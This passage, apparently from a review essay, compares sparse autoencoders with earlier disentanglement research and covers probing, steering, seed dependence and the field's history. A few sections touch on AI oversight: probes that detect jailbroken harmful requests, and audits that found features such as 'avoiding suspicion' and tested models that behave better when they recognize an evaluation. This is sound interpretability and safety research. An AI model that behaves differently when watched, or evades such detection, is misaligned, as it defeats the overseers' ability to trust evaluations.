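Some variables are not sparse. In text with a fixed line width, the model needs the character count on almost every token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the space that holds it as densely active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that Gemma SAE latents active on more than 10% of tokens also reflect real features. A sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from learning latents for such variables, because it penalizes them on nearly every token.

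For other concepts, the number active at once may be small but still larger than most SAEs allow. The unexplained remainder shrank as L0 rose, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favored an L0 of about 200, far above the 40 or so that many SAEs use. An L0 of 200 would still be sparse in an SAE with tens of thousands of latents.

### Comparing real activations with synthetic ones

If activations are just sums of features, then adding up suitable latents should produce something the model treats as a real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this in an early layer of GPT-2. They took a real activation and moved it in 100 small steps toward a target, recording how much the final layer changed. The change usually starts slowly and then accelerates. They compared four kinds of target:

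- another real activation;
- a random vector from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations;
- a sum of random latents that are about as common as those in a real activation and have the same strengths;
- a sum of latents that also have similar angles to the strongest latent as in a real activation.

The table shows the step at which the final layer changed fastest, and how much the distribution of these steps differed from the distribution for real targets (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap).

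| Target | Average step of fastest change | Difference from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Gaussian vector | 52.5 | 0.45 |
| Latents matched by frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Latents matched by frequency and angle | 43.5 | 0.11 |

Both sums of latents resembled real activations more than the Gaussian vectors did, so the SAE had captured something that the covariance misses. But the model still responded differently to a random collection of latents than to a real activation. The angles between latents clearly mattered, although part of the better-matched targets' advantage came from being closer to the starting point.

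Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that an activation is not just a "bag of SAE latents". Their result is consistent with the claim that contributions add up, since their most realistic synthetic activations were also sums. But some sums were much more realistic than others, as we would expect if concepts are related. For example, a random collection of latents might include "dog" without "animal".

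A second experiment found a larger difference between real and synthetic activations. Small changes to a real activation have little effect on the final layer, as if the model were correcting errors. The same changes had more effect when made to any kind of synthetic activation, including the best-matched sums. This could be because the researchers didn't match some relations between latents, or because the SAE's atoms are wrong. The study used only ten-token prompts and one early layer, so later layers may differ.

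Because of the protected regions, the effects of directions on the output also need not add up, even if the directions themselves add up within an activation. The output may barely change after a small push along a direction and then change sharply after a larger one, as it did between weekdays. A linear formula for steering is therefore reliable only for small changes around a given activation.

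### Training models to be sparse

Researchers can also try to make the assumption true. Barez and colleagues attribute superposition to design choices that let networks pack many features into few dimensions. They cite work from 2025 and 2026 that restricts this packing by training models with sparse activations or sparse weights, which limits how many units can help represent a feature.

Sparse activations in a model trained to have them would not show that ordinary models are sparse. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that each unit stands for one concept, since a sparse network could still tile a continuous quantity with many units, as an SAE does. But researchers could train SAEs on a sparse model and an ordinary one with similar abilities, then check whether the SAEs' features depend less on the random seed when the activations fit the sparsity assumption better.

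### A weaker form of the assumption

The claim that fits the evidence best is that many concepts are directions, some need several dimensions, and their contributions add up. Engels and colleagues proposed a version of the superposition hypothesis that allows for this. With a term $r$ for whatever doesn't fit, it becomes

$$x \approx \sum_i V_i f_i + r.$$

Each $f_i$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the columns of $V_i$ span the concept's subspace. The original assumption is the special case where every list has one entry. Most of the lists are zero on a given input, but a few, such as the one for character count, may be nonzero on nearly every input. Nobody yet knows how large $r$ is in a typical model, because the SAE's errors are mixed in with it.

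This version requires less of an SAE. An invertible matrix can mix the axes in $V_i$ without changing the activation if $f_i$ changes to match, just as it could for a whole dictionary. The concept's space can therefore be well defined even when its axes are not. Structural identifiability would then require an SAE to find the right groups of latents and the space each group spans, but each latent would not have to match a variable in the network. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that researchers have to choose the form of the features before a theorem about recovering them can apply. Tests of agreement between runs would also have to change. Two SAEs could agree completely on the curve for the character count and still have different latents along it, so researchers should compare the spaces and curves that groups of latents represent as well as individual atoms.

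## Tests against labeled concepts and supervised methods

An SAE could be useful even if activations fit its assumptions only roughly. Locatello and colleagues found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably let classifiers learn from fewer examples, and they asked disentanglement researchers to show a concrete benefit. SAE researchers can look for one by choosing a task, collecting labels for it, and comparing the SAE with a simpler method that uses the same labels.

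### Detecting a known concept

The simplest alternative to an SAE is a linear probe trained directly on the activations. The probe can use all the information in an activation, some of which an SAE discards. But the SAE might do better when labels are scarce. If one latent represents the concept, a classifier trained on the latents only has to find that one, while a probe on the activations has to fit thousands of weights.

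Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token. For the SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained directly on the activations. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

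Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had the baselines. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus SAE probes, and compared the two choices on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

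SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the harder conditions, which were expected to favor them. To create these conditions, the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. The result for scarce data closely resembles what Locatello and colleagues found about learning speed.

SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One of eight such tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in French translations after training on English texts. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

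Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved how the baseline combined tokens by adding a small attention mechanism that learns which ones matter, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that promising SAE results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

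### Detecting harmful intent

Most of the 113 tasks have little to do with safety. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on a safety-related task. They trained probes to detect whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Others came with an added instruction that made them harmless, such as a request to count the words in the harmful text. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and added instructions that were not in the training data.

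A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training distribution and above 0.999 on a new one. No single SAE latent could fit the training data well. Probes on around 20 latents fitted it almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the new data. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns than one on the whole activation.

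Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on test data like the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. The reconstructions had therefore lost some useful information, and this kind of loss can go unnoticed until the probe is tested on different data.

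The team could not tell why the SAE latents did worse. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could not capture it with a few latents. Or the SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. Either way, a researcher who wants to detect harmful requests is better off with the linear probe, which also takes much less compute. These results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

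### Steering toward a named concept

A concept's direction can be used to steer a model's output toward the concept as well as to detect it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for both tasks in *AxBench*. For each of two layers in two Gemma models, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatic descriptions of SAE latents. A language model generated 144 training examples for each concept, half of them containing the concept.

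To score steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
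| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

In the two SAE rows, using the labels instead of the automatic descriptions to choose a latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAEs contained useful latents, but the descriptions often pointed to the wrong ones. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so even 0.917 is not impressive.

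A direction that detects a concept in the input may do little to produce it in the output. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected a concept didn't improve steering. The linear probe had the same problem, since it was among the best at detection but steered even worse than the SAE latents.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this benchmark underestimated SAEs. They labeled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, dropped latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Random latents labeled with their Neuronpedia descriptions did about as badly as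 in the original benchmark.

But the new test is also easier, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a promising latent, while Wu and colleagues started with a concept and looked for a way to steer toward it. The LoRA score also comes from a different set of concepts, and simpler labels seem to help in general, since prompting also scored higher with them. The study is good evidence that some SAE latents steer well, but someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept still can't count on finding a latent that does so.

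### Changing one concept without changing others

The steering benchmark checks whether the intended concept appears, but not whether other concepts also change. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether they do, using generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They compared several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and controlled how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training data.

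The SAEs did fairly well on the metrics that disentanglement researchers used. Most latents predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over several latents. A probe's accuracy typically kept improving until it used about ten latents. Supervised probes still matched the concepts better than any SAE unless the correlation in the training data was very high.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with the best latent for each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and measured the effect on every other value. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ after steering with the latent for value $i$. The selectivity of that latent is

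$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|},$$

where the sum covers only the values of other concepts. For a TopK SAE on Gemma with weakly correlated concepts, the average was 0.45. The side effects together were therefore about 2.2 times as large as the intended effect. As there are seven to nine other values, a typical side effect was roughly a quarter to a third of the intended one. For a ReLU SAE it was about half.

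Some of this could come from the strength of the intervention, which set each latent to five times its highest normal value. But as in the steering benchmark, a good detection score did not predict what the latent would do.

Steering with two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, so the side effects didn't come from interactions between latents. In the earlier color and shape example, the effects of atoms $p$ and $q$ also added up, even though each atom changed both scores. Researchers who want separate controls therefore have to test for side effects directly.

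### A dictionary made from labels

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing how high a score is possible. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) addressed this by building a supervised dictionary for one task. GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 uses three attributes for this task: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and their order.

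The researchers gave each value of an attribute its own atom. For example, the atom for "Mary" as the right answer is the average activation over all prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

The overall average plus a prompt's three atoms approximates the prompt's activation. An edit meant to make GPT-2 treat "Anna" as the answer subtracted $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $u_{\text{Anna}}$. The test was whether GPT-2 then responded as it would to a prompt that contained "Anna".

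They then tried the same edits with SAEs by removing one latent and adding another. ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, especially when the researchers picked the latents that best fitted each edit. Picking latents by how well they matched a name or position was less effective.

This is one of the better results for SAEs on known concepts, but the setup helped them a lot. These SAEs were trained only on sentences of this kind, and the TopK SAEs were allowed three active latents to match the three attributes. ReLU SAEs did worse when trained on ordinary web text than when trained on the task.

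Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because an edit can change the answer by replacing more than the intended attribute. For example, a dictionary with one atom for each combination of names and order would need only one latent per prompt. Swapping that latent would change the answer, but it would also replace everything else about the prompt. Their comparison also depends on having the right attributes, and finding them took a detailed earlier study of this one task.

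### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In all these comparisons, researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know this. Training a linear probe requires examples of the concept, while an SAE produces thousands of candidate concepts that nobody had to think of first.

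Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about text. Suppose a researcher has a collection of news headlines and knows how much engagement each one received. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selects latents that predict engagement, and has a language model describe them. One description might be "mentions protests", and the researcher can test the hypothesis that mentioning protests predicts engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

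Other researchers have used SAEs to study preference data, the human judgments that companies use to train chatbots. They found that raters in some datasets tended to prefer toxic responses and reject ones that emphasized environmental sustainability. A comparison of two versions of the OLMo 2 language model showed that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, a difference few people would have thought to test for.

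Circuit tracing applies the same idea to a model's computation. It uses close relatives of SAEs to find which features are active while a model works on a task and how they affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was already active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". The model then ended the line with "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that it had planned the rhyme.

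Anthropic also uses SAEs to audit its own models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists SAE features among the interpretability methods Anthropic tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. For the model in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, they used gradients to identify which features mattered causally. The features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

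Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a related experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, then observed its behavior in situations designed to tempt it to misbehave. This test is valuable because a model that recognizes an evaluation may behave better than it otherwise would. The directions for such an experiment can come from an SAE or from labeled examples.

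These audits are evidence that a leading laboratory finds SAEs worth using, but weaker evidence that SAEs are better than the alternatives. Testing that would require giving the same audit to people with different tools.

### How well the division of labor holds up

Peng, Movva and colleagues propose that researchers use SAEs mainly to discover unknown concepts, and point out that other methods work better for known ones. Google DeepMind's project on harmful intent shows how SAEs can complement these methods. One of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and corrected the data. The linear probe benefited from this correction, so comparing it with the SAE may understate how useful the SAE was.

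Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Once an SAE has led researchers to the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more engagement, they can test it without the latent by labeling the headlines for protests directly. But this test can't reveal concepts that the SAE missed. Since SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features, another run might have led to other hypotheses. Missed concepts matter much more to someone who wants to rule out dangerous behavior than to a social scientist who wants a few good ideas.

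Simple baselines can sometimes lead to discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent for punctuation that helped distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended in a period. When they later ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have drawn the same conclusion from the probe. An SAE can still separate several such patterns that a single probe mixes together.

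SAEs have also done well on some known concepts. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labels were scarce, suppressing SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche, since they often involve simple concepts that an SAE can easily capture. The proposed division seems to describe correctly where SAEs have done best so far, but it doesn't imply that they must fail on known concepts.

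### Where labels enter

Researchers train SAEs without labels, but most of these tests used labels afterward. Kantamneni and colleagues used them to pick the latents for each probe, and Mueller and colleagues used them to pick the latent for each concept. Settings can depend on labels too. Kantamneni and colleagues chose SAEs with a high L0 because these scored best in a preliminary comparison on the same 113 tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their labeling method by hand to improve steering on seven forums, though they held out four forums and one of the two layers.

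Disentanglement researchers used labels in much the same way to choose penalty strengths. Locatello and colleagues asked them to disclose such supervision, and most of the SAE studies here do so clearly. The risk is that readers will credit the unsupervised dictionary with a result that depended on the labels.

Labels play a different role in hypothesis generation, where researchers want to explain the labels themselves, here the engagement figures for headlines. But among thousands of latents, some will predict engagement by chance, so researchers need to test the resulting hypotheses on headlines they didn't use to select the latents.

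A fair comparison of SAEs and supervised methods on known concepts uses the same labels for both. In the steering benchmark, the labeled examples were enough to find an SAE latent that detected the concept well, but a linear probe trained on the same examples did slightly better. The SAE had also required a large training run beforehand. That training run is easier to justify if many people use the same SAE for many concepts, as they can with the published SAEs for Gemma.

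## What happened to disentanglement research after 2019

After 2019, many disentanglement researchers began using some labels, and others moved to related subjects. A few now work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAE research had several setbacks in 2025, so the history of disentanglement research is some evidence about what could happen next.

### Whether the field shrank

The available counts don't show that the proof of impossibility ended disentanglement research. In *Disentangling disentanglement*, Prabhu counted 12 papers with the word in their titles at NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference. A 2017 workshop on the subject had more than 20 papers and talks, but the two counts measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 2019 conference also took place only a year after Locatello and colleagues posted the first version of their critique on November 29, 2018. Olivier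 Bachem, a coauthor of the critique, had three papers on the subject at the conference.

Later counts aren't much more helpful. *Visualize ICLR 2023 OpenReview Data* ranks the keywords of papers submitted to ICLR, another large conference. Disentanglement is not among the top 50 for 2023, but the ranking doesn't show where it stood the year before. Rank is also a poor measure of activity in a growing field. Submissions rose from 3,407 to 4,966 between the two years, so a subject with 30 papers in each year would have fallen from 0.88% to 0.60% of submissions.

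Surveys from the period describe a busy field. In *Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote that the field was attracting more and more attention, and *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) lists active work on image generation, medical imaging and graphs. People who write surveys have some reason to present their subject as active. But the critique by Locatello and colleagues is still widely read. In March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked it 12th among the most influential papers from its conference.

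The field's subject changed, though there is no good evidence that the field as a whole declined. Wang and colleagues distinguish methods that give each factor one or a few latent variables of its own from methods that give a whole vector to a broad factor, such as a person's identity or pose. Researchers tested the first kind on simple synthetic images and used the second kind on real tasks, such as swapping one face for another. Wang and colleagues describe the first kind as mostly early theoretical exploration. The original program of learning one variable per cause without labels seems to have lost its central place, even though the word "disentanglement" remained in use.

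### Where the people and questions went

Weak supervision was the most direct response. *Modular Representations for Weak Disentanglement* (2022) describes several forms of it. Some researchers labeled every factor in a small part of the data, others labeled only some of the factors, and others used information about how examples relate to one another, such as pairs of images that share a factor.

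The earlier example of a disk with size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ shows why such pairs help. Suppose two pictures differ only in size, by an amount $\Delta$. In the true representation, one variable changes. In the representation rotated by 45 degrees, both do:

$$\Delta z_1' = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \Delta z_2' = -\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A method that assumes few factors change within a pair therefore selects the true representation, without a label identifying size as the factor that changed. But someone has to find suitable pairs. If size and brightness always changed together by the same amount, the same method would select the rotated variables.

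Other researchers turned to nonlinear independent component analysis, which aims to prove which assumptions are enough to recover the true factors. The guarantees vary in strength. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) describes a weak form of identifiability, in which a method recovers the true factors $g$ only up to a transformation $Ag + b$. The matrix $A$ can mix factors such as size and brightness, so a method can have this guarantee without being disentangled in the original sense.

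Causal representation learning dropped the assumption that the factors are independent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a swinging pendulum lit by a lamp. The lamp's position and the pendulum's angle together determine the shadow's position and length, so a method that requires independent variables can't have one for each of these quantities. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) handles such cases with pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention. If someone moves the lamp, the shadow moves too, and the method has to identify which variable the person changed directly. The paper builds on earlier work by Locatello and colleagues that used similar pairs, and treats ordinary disentanglement as the special case where no factor influences another. It gives what its authors believe is the first guarantee in this setting for any unknown causal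 graph.

Some of the same people made this move, including Bernhard Schölkopf, who co-wrote the 2019 study. He and his colleagues argued that automatic disentanglement is a necessary step toward learning causal mechanisms at scale. As the causality survey points out, it isn't sufficient, because researchers still have to find the causal links between the factors.

The organizers of the Causal Representation Learning workshop (2022) still called the subject young. The workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2022) lists two papers that Schölkopf co-wrote and a talk on partial disentanglement that relied on sparsity. The sparsity was in how variables influence one another, not in the code as in an SAE.

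At the next year's workshop, Locatello (2023) gave an invited talk, *Identifiability lessons learned scaling up causal discovery and causal representation learning*. The NeurIPS program for that workshop also lists a talk by Kiho Park on the linear representation hypothesis in language models, a hypothesis close to the assumption behind SAEs. So the two research communities had some contact in the year SAEs for language models first became popular. NeurIPS (2024) lists Locatello and Kun Zhang among the organizers of the following workshop, and both have since co-written papers on whether SAE features are reproducible.

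Meanwhile, large generative models offered much of the control that disentanglement researchers had hoped for. A user of a text-to-image model can ask for "a small green apple" and then for a red one, whether or not the model has separate variables for size and color. But people who wanted to understand these models still had to ask what variables the models contain.

### Why researchers changed course

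Researchers in the field most often cite the impossibility theorem as the reason for the turn to supervision. *Modular Representations for Weak Disentanglement* and *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* both do so, and the causality survey credits the 2019 theory and experiments together. IEEE's *Disentangled representation learning*, an unsigned overview, also mentions the large variation across random seeds. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a paper that introduces a supervised method has an obvious reason to cite a proof that unsupervised methods can't work.

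The theorem also can't be the whole explanation. It didn't rule out methods with suitable assumptions, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen had published a similar result 20 years earlier without stopping this line of research. The experiments provided evidence the theorem couldn't, that the built-in preferences of existing methods weren't reliable enough. It seems more likely that the theorem and experiments together changed people's minds, and that later papers mostly cite the theorem because it can be stated in one sentence.

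The study did not persuade everyone. In *VAE4 Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a post for a university course, Feng (2021) recalls that the study won a best paper award and caused "huge controversy". Feng thought some of its arguments were poorly supported but most of its conclusions were valuable for later work. Two years later, the causality survey still described the possibility of unsupervised disentanglement as a matter of debate.

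Toy data and weak practical benefits explain the move to broad factors better than the theorem does, because the theorem applies to two factors as much as to ten. Wang and colleagues write that real applications usually involve only two or a few broad factors. Someone who wants to swap faces needs to separate identity from pose, and has little use for ten latent variables that each control one detail.

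The evidence for competition from scaling is mostly about timing. Between the 2022 and 2023 conferences in the keyword ranking, "diffusion model" rose from 173rd to 14th and "large language model" from 208th to 32nd. The organizers of the Causal Representation Learning workshop (2023) presented their subject as an alternative to ever-larger models that learn only statistical correlations, so they did see those models as rivals. But none of these sources describes anyone leaving disentanglement research because of them. The turn to weak supervision was well under way by 2020, before this surge, so scaling can't have caused it, though it may have drawn away attention and new students later.

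### Sparse autoencoders from 2023 to 2026

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote several of the SAE studies described earlier, credits two teams with inventing SAEs in 2023, one led by Cunningham and the other by Bricken at Anthropic. The basic method is older, since Nelson and colleagues trace the TopK function to a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. But the two teams made the method popular for studying language models.

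Enthusiasm for SAEs peaked in 2024. Researchers scaled them up to the largest models, and Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified, which made it mention the bridge constantly. New SAE designs followed quickly. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the growth to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who mentored many young researchers. Social factors like this are little evidence of whether a method works, and they could make a field grow and shrink faster than the evidence justifies.

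Several negative results appeared in 2025, including the random-network study by Heap and colleagues, two studies of seed dependence, and tests in which SAEs performed worse than simple baselines. Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons. They began to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations, hoping to find the units of its computation and not just its concepts.

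In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority, partly because of its results on harmful requests. Garriga-Alonso considers this the turning point, but describes the team as stopping its SAE work to study probes, which goes further than what the team announced. The announcement was still unusually significant because the team had trained the published Gemma SAEs that many other researchers relied on.

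Researchers continued to work on SAEs after that, but paid more attention to whether SAEs work. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues published their comparison with partly random SAEs. Chanin's audit of the benchmarks and the theory by Nelson and colleagues also came out in 2026. Anthropic kept using SAEs to audit new models.

In disentanglement research, the impossibility proof and the experiments came first, and researchers then looked for assumptions that would avoid the impossibility. For SAEs, by contrast, disappointing results on practical tasks did the most damage, and much of the theory about when runs should agree came afterward. A better theory may therefore not bring back people who left because linear probes worked better. They would probably want to see an SAE beat other methods on a task they care about.

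### Researchers who drew the parallel

In October 2024, while SAEs were still very popular, Menon and colleagues presented them as a new use of the autoencoder approach behind disentanglement. They cited the 2019 study and a 2021 paper by Träuble and colleagues as evidence of that approach's limits.

Mueller and colleagues also see a precedent in disentanglement and causal representation learning, which have a rich literature on when the true variables can be found. But they note that researchers in those fields try to learn a representation from scratch, while interpretability researchers want a simplified causal model of a network that already exists. They use the idea of disentanglement to argue that if steering one concept also changes others, researchers have less reason to expect that steering to work the same way in a new context.

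The comparison by Nelson and colleagues deserves some weight because one of the three, Francesco Locatello, was the lead author of the 2019 study. They call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement, given that people use SAEs for steering and oversight. They don't conclude that SAEs are hopeless, and they try to meet the requirement by changing the SAE's design and proving when separate runs will agree. They treat an SAE as a statistical estimator whose reliability they can study, without assuming that its features are meaningful.

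Disentanglement theorists took the same approach after 2019, stating extra assumptions and then proving what followed from them. Locatello's involvement doesn't show that the two problems are the same, because someone who spent years on identifiability is likely to notice it elsewhere and may give less attention to other kinds of problems. Zhang's group reached a similar view in a different way. In May 2025, Song and colleagues, with Zhang as the last author, argued that the field should prioritize consistent features.

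*Can Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Foundation Models Support the Lofty Goals*, a practitioner's blog post about SAEs for pathology images, cites disentanglement research as a reminder that sparsity doesn't guarantee interpretable concepts. The author's team wanted to block a misleading variable that their model was partly using to classify patients, but no SAE latent correlated with it. Blocking unwanted latents also generally reduced the model's overall performance.

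As one remedy, the post suggests giving the SAE information about known confounders during training, such as which scanner produced an image. This would be a form of weak supervision. Other SAE researchers have taken similar steps, such as fixing some atoms near the average embedding of a labeled class or training on pairs of samples that differ in a few concepts. Part of SAE research is therefore already following the path disentanglement researchers took, although most published SAEs still use no such information.

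### How soon each field checked its methods

Higgins and colleagues presented β-VAE at a conference in 2017, and the first SAE papers on language models appeared in 2023. After those dates, the two fields took about the same time to run large seed studies, but SAE researchers took longer to audit their metrics.

| Check | Disentanglement program | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| First prominent papers | 2017 | 2023 |
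| Large studies of random seeds | November 2018 | 2025 |
| Controls with random networks | 2017, in the β-VAE paper | 2023 for a one-layer model, 2025 for larger ones |
| Controls with partly random SAEs | Not applicable | February 2026 |
| Audits of the standard metrics | November 2018 | 2026 |

The starting dates are somewhat arbitrary, since Yoshua Bengio was writing about disentangling factors of variation in 2013, the year of Makhzani and Frey's paper. Some small checks, such as the first comparison of seeds on GPT-2, also came earlier than the table shows. That check and the one-layer comparison with a random network were reassuring, but neither result held in general for other SAE designs and larger models. The early SAE researchers did test for these problems, but their tests were too narrow to find them.

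The later metric audit is partly excusable because SAE researchers had no known factors and first had to build a substitute for them. Makelov and colleagues built one from labels for a single task, in work presented in 2025, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used synthetic features a year later. The benchmark collection it audits dates only from 2024, so the delay was shorter than it appears in the table.

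A bigger difference is that Locatello and colleagues ran the seed study and the metric comparison together, on the same models. SAE researchers have spread these checks over many papers with different models, designs and matching rules, which has probably made the problems harder to see as a whole. But SAE researchers have also tried a wider range of controls, including several that disentanglement researchers had no use for.

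### Whether the retreat from SAEs went too far

Garriga-Alonso thinks that people who say SAEs don't work, and that researchers should do something else, are overcorrecting for the earlier hype. Garriga-Alonso knows the problems with SAEs, having co-written the papers on feature hedging and on setting L0 too low. The view doesn't come from personal success either, since SAEs were no help in Garriga-Alonso's own interpretability research, which used networks small enough to analyze by hand.

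The argument starts from the fact that many SAE latents are interpretable and that, for many of the simple concepts in SAEBench, some latent predicts the concept well. Garriga-Alonso also thinks the random-network result mainly shows that automatic interpretation is still poor, and that better language models should improve it. That may be partly right, since Heap and colleagues found differences between trained and random networks that the scores missed. But random controls also came close to trained SAEs on probing, which doesn't use written descriptions.

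Incomplete reconstruction need not be a serious problem either, according to Garriga-Alonso. SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, but Sam Marks and colleagues found a way to work with the rest. They write an activation as

$$x = \hat{x} + e,$$

where $e$ is the SAE's error, and treat $e$ as one more part of the circuit they are studying. If $e$ has little effect on a behavior, the latents account for it well. If its effect is large, the researcher knows that something important is missing. Anthropic used this approach for the many circuits in its 2025 study of how a model plans rhymes and solves other tasks.

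This helps guard against missing information, but it can't detect a wrong dictionary. In the example with animals and dogs, the dictionary with absorption leaves no error, yet it would lead a researcher to conclude that the animal latent plays no part when the model reads about dogs.

Garriga-Alonso is also optimistic because researchers have tried few of the possible improvements. For example, an encoder could use earlier tokens to select which latents are active on the current token, or it could be trained to select them with reinforcement learning. Models may also represent concepts as something other than directions. Under the Minkowski representation hypothesis, features are points in between a set of archetypes. Methods based on the correct account of how models represent concepts might work much better.

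If finding a model's concepts is the only way to fully understand how it works, poor results so far are a reason to improve SAEs, not abandon them. But that claim assumes the model has a definite set of concepts to find, which Smith doubts. And someone who only wants to detect lies doesn't need a full understanding. Garriga-Alonso says linear probes work incredibly well for that task. DeepMind's decision makes sense for a team with such a goal, even if other researchers are right to keep working on SAEs.

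The history of disentanglement partly supports Garriga-Alonso, because researchers made real progress after the 2019 critique. But they did so by changing the assumptions, and often by adding supervision, rather than by tuning the original methods until they worked.
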